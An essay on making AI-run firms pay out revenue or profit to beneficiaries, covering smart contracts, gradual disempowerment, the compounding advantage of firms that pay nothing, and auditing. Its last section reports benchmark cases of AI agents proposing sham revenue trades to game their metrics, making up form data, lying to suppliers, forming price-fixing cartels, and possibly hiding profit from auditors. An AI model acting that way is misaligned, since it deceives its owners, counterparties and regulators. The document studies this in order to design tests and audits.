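A smart contract is a program on a blockchain, a record that many computers maintain together. It can move digital money according to fixed rules without anyone's approval, so it might seem to remove the need for an enforcer. If the rules send half of each receipt to the beneficiaries, a manager with no power to change the program cannot keep that half.

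Curve, an exchange for digital currencies, has used this method. In 2020 holders of its token, CRV, voted to send half of the trading fees to holders who locked up their tokens for a period. The other half goes to the people who supplied the currencies for trading. The program can divide the fee reliably because the trade happens inside it, so no manager receives the money first.

Most firms receive money outside the contract. If customers pay 100 into an AI-run firm's bank account and the manager forwards only 40 to the contract, the contract correctly pays the beneficiaries 20 and the firm keeps the other 80. The manager could also ask customers to pay a different company. A law could require banks and card companies to send customers' payments straight to the contract, but then the rule would depend on those companies and on whoever supervised them.

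A smart contract also suits a revenue rule better than a profit rule. It can record the money it receives, but it cannot verify that a supplier's bill is honest, so someone must report the costs. If the AI manager does so, the contract will automatically divide whatever profit the manager reports.

Automatic payment can still help because it would stop managers from delaying or quietly skipping payments, and anyone could see a missing transfer. But someone usually keeps the power to change the program. At Curve, the token holders have that power and also receive the payments, so they have little reason to vote for a cut. The public would be in a weaker position if a company or legislature held that power.

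### The power to amend

Alaska's legislators cut the dividend even though most of the people who lost money could vote against them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) gives a reason to expect public influence to weaken further. It argues that governments serve citizens partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI systems do the work and AI companies pay most of the tax, a government loses less by ignoring everyone else. This can happen without any AI system seizing power, as ordinary competition gradually shifts the money and the decisions to AI.

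Lawmakers would then have less reason to protect the payments required by payout rules, just as people came to depend on them. A strike would not threaten a firm that employed nobody. The companies that owed the payments would still have money to lobby with, and the government might want the same money for other things.

One reply is that political influence does not depend only on work. Pensioners in many democracies have protected their incomes by voting in large numbers. This is evidence for the reply, but pensioners have working relatives who expect pensions of their own, and most countries still need plenty of workers. Nobody knows whether the same protection would last if hardly anyone worked.

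Oil states are a closer comparison, since their governments can raise money without taxing many people. Some political scientists have argued that this helps autocrats stay in power. But a 2011 study by Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over many decades and found no general tendency for resource wealth to cause dictatorship. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Oil states still need people to run schools, hospitals and most businesses, though, so even those that fit Kulveit's argument worst are a much milder test of it than an economy run by AI would be.

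Another reply is that voters could write the payments into a constitution now, while they still have influence. Alaska's constitution has protected the principal of the state's fund, but judges and officials would still have to enforce a constitutional payout. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, those officials would have less reason to side with the public.

People could also use AI systems to read bills, track missed payments and organise campaigns, which might make up for some of their lost bargaining power. Companies would have the same tools, and probably better ones. The argument and the replies to it are largely conjecture, because no country has yet had an economy that could do without most people's labour.

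### Competition from firms that pay nothing

A payout rule can work within one firm and still fail if that firm shrinks relative to its rivals. Suppose two AI-run firms each start with capital of 100 and earn 20 per cent a year on it. If one keeps all its profit and the other pays out half, the first grows by 20 per cent a year and the second by 10 per cent.

| After | Firm that keeps everything | Firm that pays out half | Ratio |
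|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 619 | 259 | 2.4 |
| 20 years | 3,834 | 673 | 5.7 |
| 30 years | 23,738 | 1,745 | 13.6 |

If two firms each start with capital of 100 and earn 20 per cent a year, and the first reinvests everything while the second pays half its earnings to beneficiaries, the ratio of their capital after 30 years is 1.2³⁰ to 1.1³⁰, or about 14 to 1. The second firm has by then paid out a total of 1,645, but it controls only about 7 per cent of the two firms' combined capital. The first firm could spend more on computing and on lobbying against the payout rule.

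This arithmetic probably overstates the gap, because few firms can earn 20 per cent on capital that has grown 237-fold. If the market had room for only 1,000 of capital in each firm, the first would reach that limit in its 13th year and the second in its 25th. Once at the limit, neither firm would have a good use for more retained profit, so paying it out would not slow its growth. But the first firm might use its 12-year lead to drive the second out of business.

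A payout rule would remove the disadvantage as long as it covered nearly all firms. If 99 of 100 equal firms paid out half their profit and one kept everything, that firm's share of total capital would grow from 1 per cent to 12 per cent after 30 years and 65 per cent after 60. Countries would therefore have an incentive to attract firms by exempting them. A large country could respond by charging firms for access to its customers unless they met the rule, but it would then have to audit firms based abroad.

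A universal rule based on profit would also miss spending on growth that firms record as a cost. In the earlier example, the firm that spent 18 of its surplus of 20 on development paid out 1 and reinvested the other 19. If the development spending earned the same return as its other investments, the firm would grow by about 19 per cent a year while fully complying with the rule.

Beneficiaries could instead reinvest what they receive. If they put every payment into firms that earn 20 per cent and leave the returns there, they have 21,993 after 30 years. Together with the 1,745 in the original firm, this equals the capital of the firm that kept all its profits. Unlike that firm's owners, they can choose where the money goes and withdraw it.

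People who live on their payments cannot reinvest them. If beneficiaries spend half of each payment, the invested half grows to 10,996. Reinvesting also requires access to equally good investments, and the fastest-growing AI firms may not sell shares to the public. Beneficiaries who reinvest everything at 5 per cent have only about 2,600. A public fund could reinvest part of the money for them, but it would then need its own payout rule.

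The firm that pays out could also raise the money again from other investors, as Easterbrook described. If it sold enough new shares each year, it could keep up with its rival, but its original owners would own a shrinking part of it. Retaining profit is a large advantage only when outside money is expensive or hard to get.

### Why AI managers might comply better than people

AI managers might follow a clear payout rule more reliably than human managers. Jensen thought managers kept cash because they wanted power and pay. An AI manager need not want either, and owners can write the payout into its instructions. Results from two benchmarks partly support this. In CoffeeBench, Claude Sonnet 5.5 refused every sham trade, though it had the same target and threat of replacement as its rival. In Make Me a Million-Bench, Claude Fable 5.2 refused to enter a false birth date on a form, while Gemini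 4 Neon twice made one up.

But models differ, and newer ones are not always more honest. Claude Opus 4.8 dropped most of the deceptive tactics that Andon Labs had seen in earlier Claude models, but some returned in Claude Fable 5, the next model it reported on. In *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, the model lied to a supplier about a competing offer, and in other simulations it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs. Owners who replaced an AI manager with a newer version would need to repeat their tests.

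Honest managers can also make mistakes with rules. The AI store manager Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but it had forgotten its own attendance policy (Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*). GPT-6.2 Astra applied a 24-hour delivery rule so strictly that it turned away paying customers. A payout rule is simpler than either of these because it needs only one calculation and one transfer on a fixed date. Ordinary software could make the payment without relying on the AI manager's memory or judgment.

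AI could also make auditing much cheaper. Human auditors usually check a sample of a large firm's transactions, but an AI auditor might read all of them. AI managers also leave an unusually full record. In CoffeeBench, one GPT-6 Astra agent told the rival in its first message that its board judged it only on revenue, and then proposed the swap. An auditor with access to the messages would have found the scheme on the first day. If cheap audits raised the chance of discovery from 25 to 80 per cent, the fine needed in the earlier example would fall from 300 to 25.

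The reliability of AI auditors is still conjecture. Managers that expected an auditor to read their messages might write less openly, and an auditor based on the same model as the managers might accept the same excuses. Using another developer's model would not be enough by itself, because Kimi K3.1 Pro agreed to the sham revenue trades in all three runs. Regulators could test auditors by planting false transactions in a firm's accounts and counting how many the auditors found.

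Researchers could test the payout rule in a similar way. They could run the coffee market with a rule that each roaster must pay out half its profit, and add a related supplier willing to overcharge. Comparing reported profits with and without the rule would show whether AI managers hide money to avoid paying it out. Repeating the test with payouts based on revenue instead of profit would show whether that change helps.
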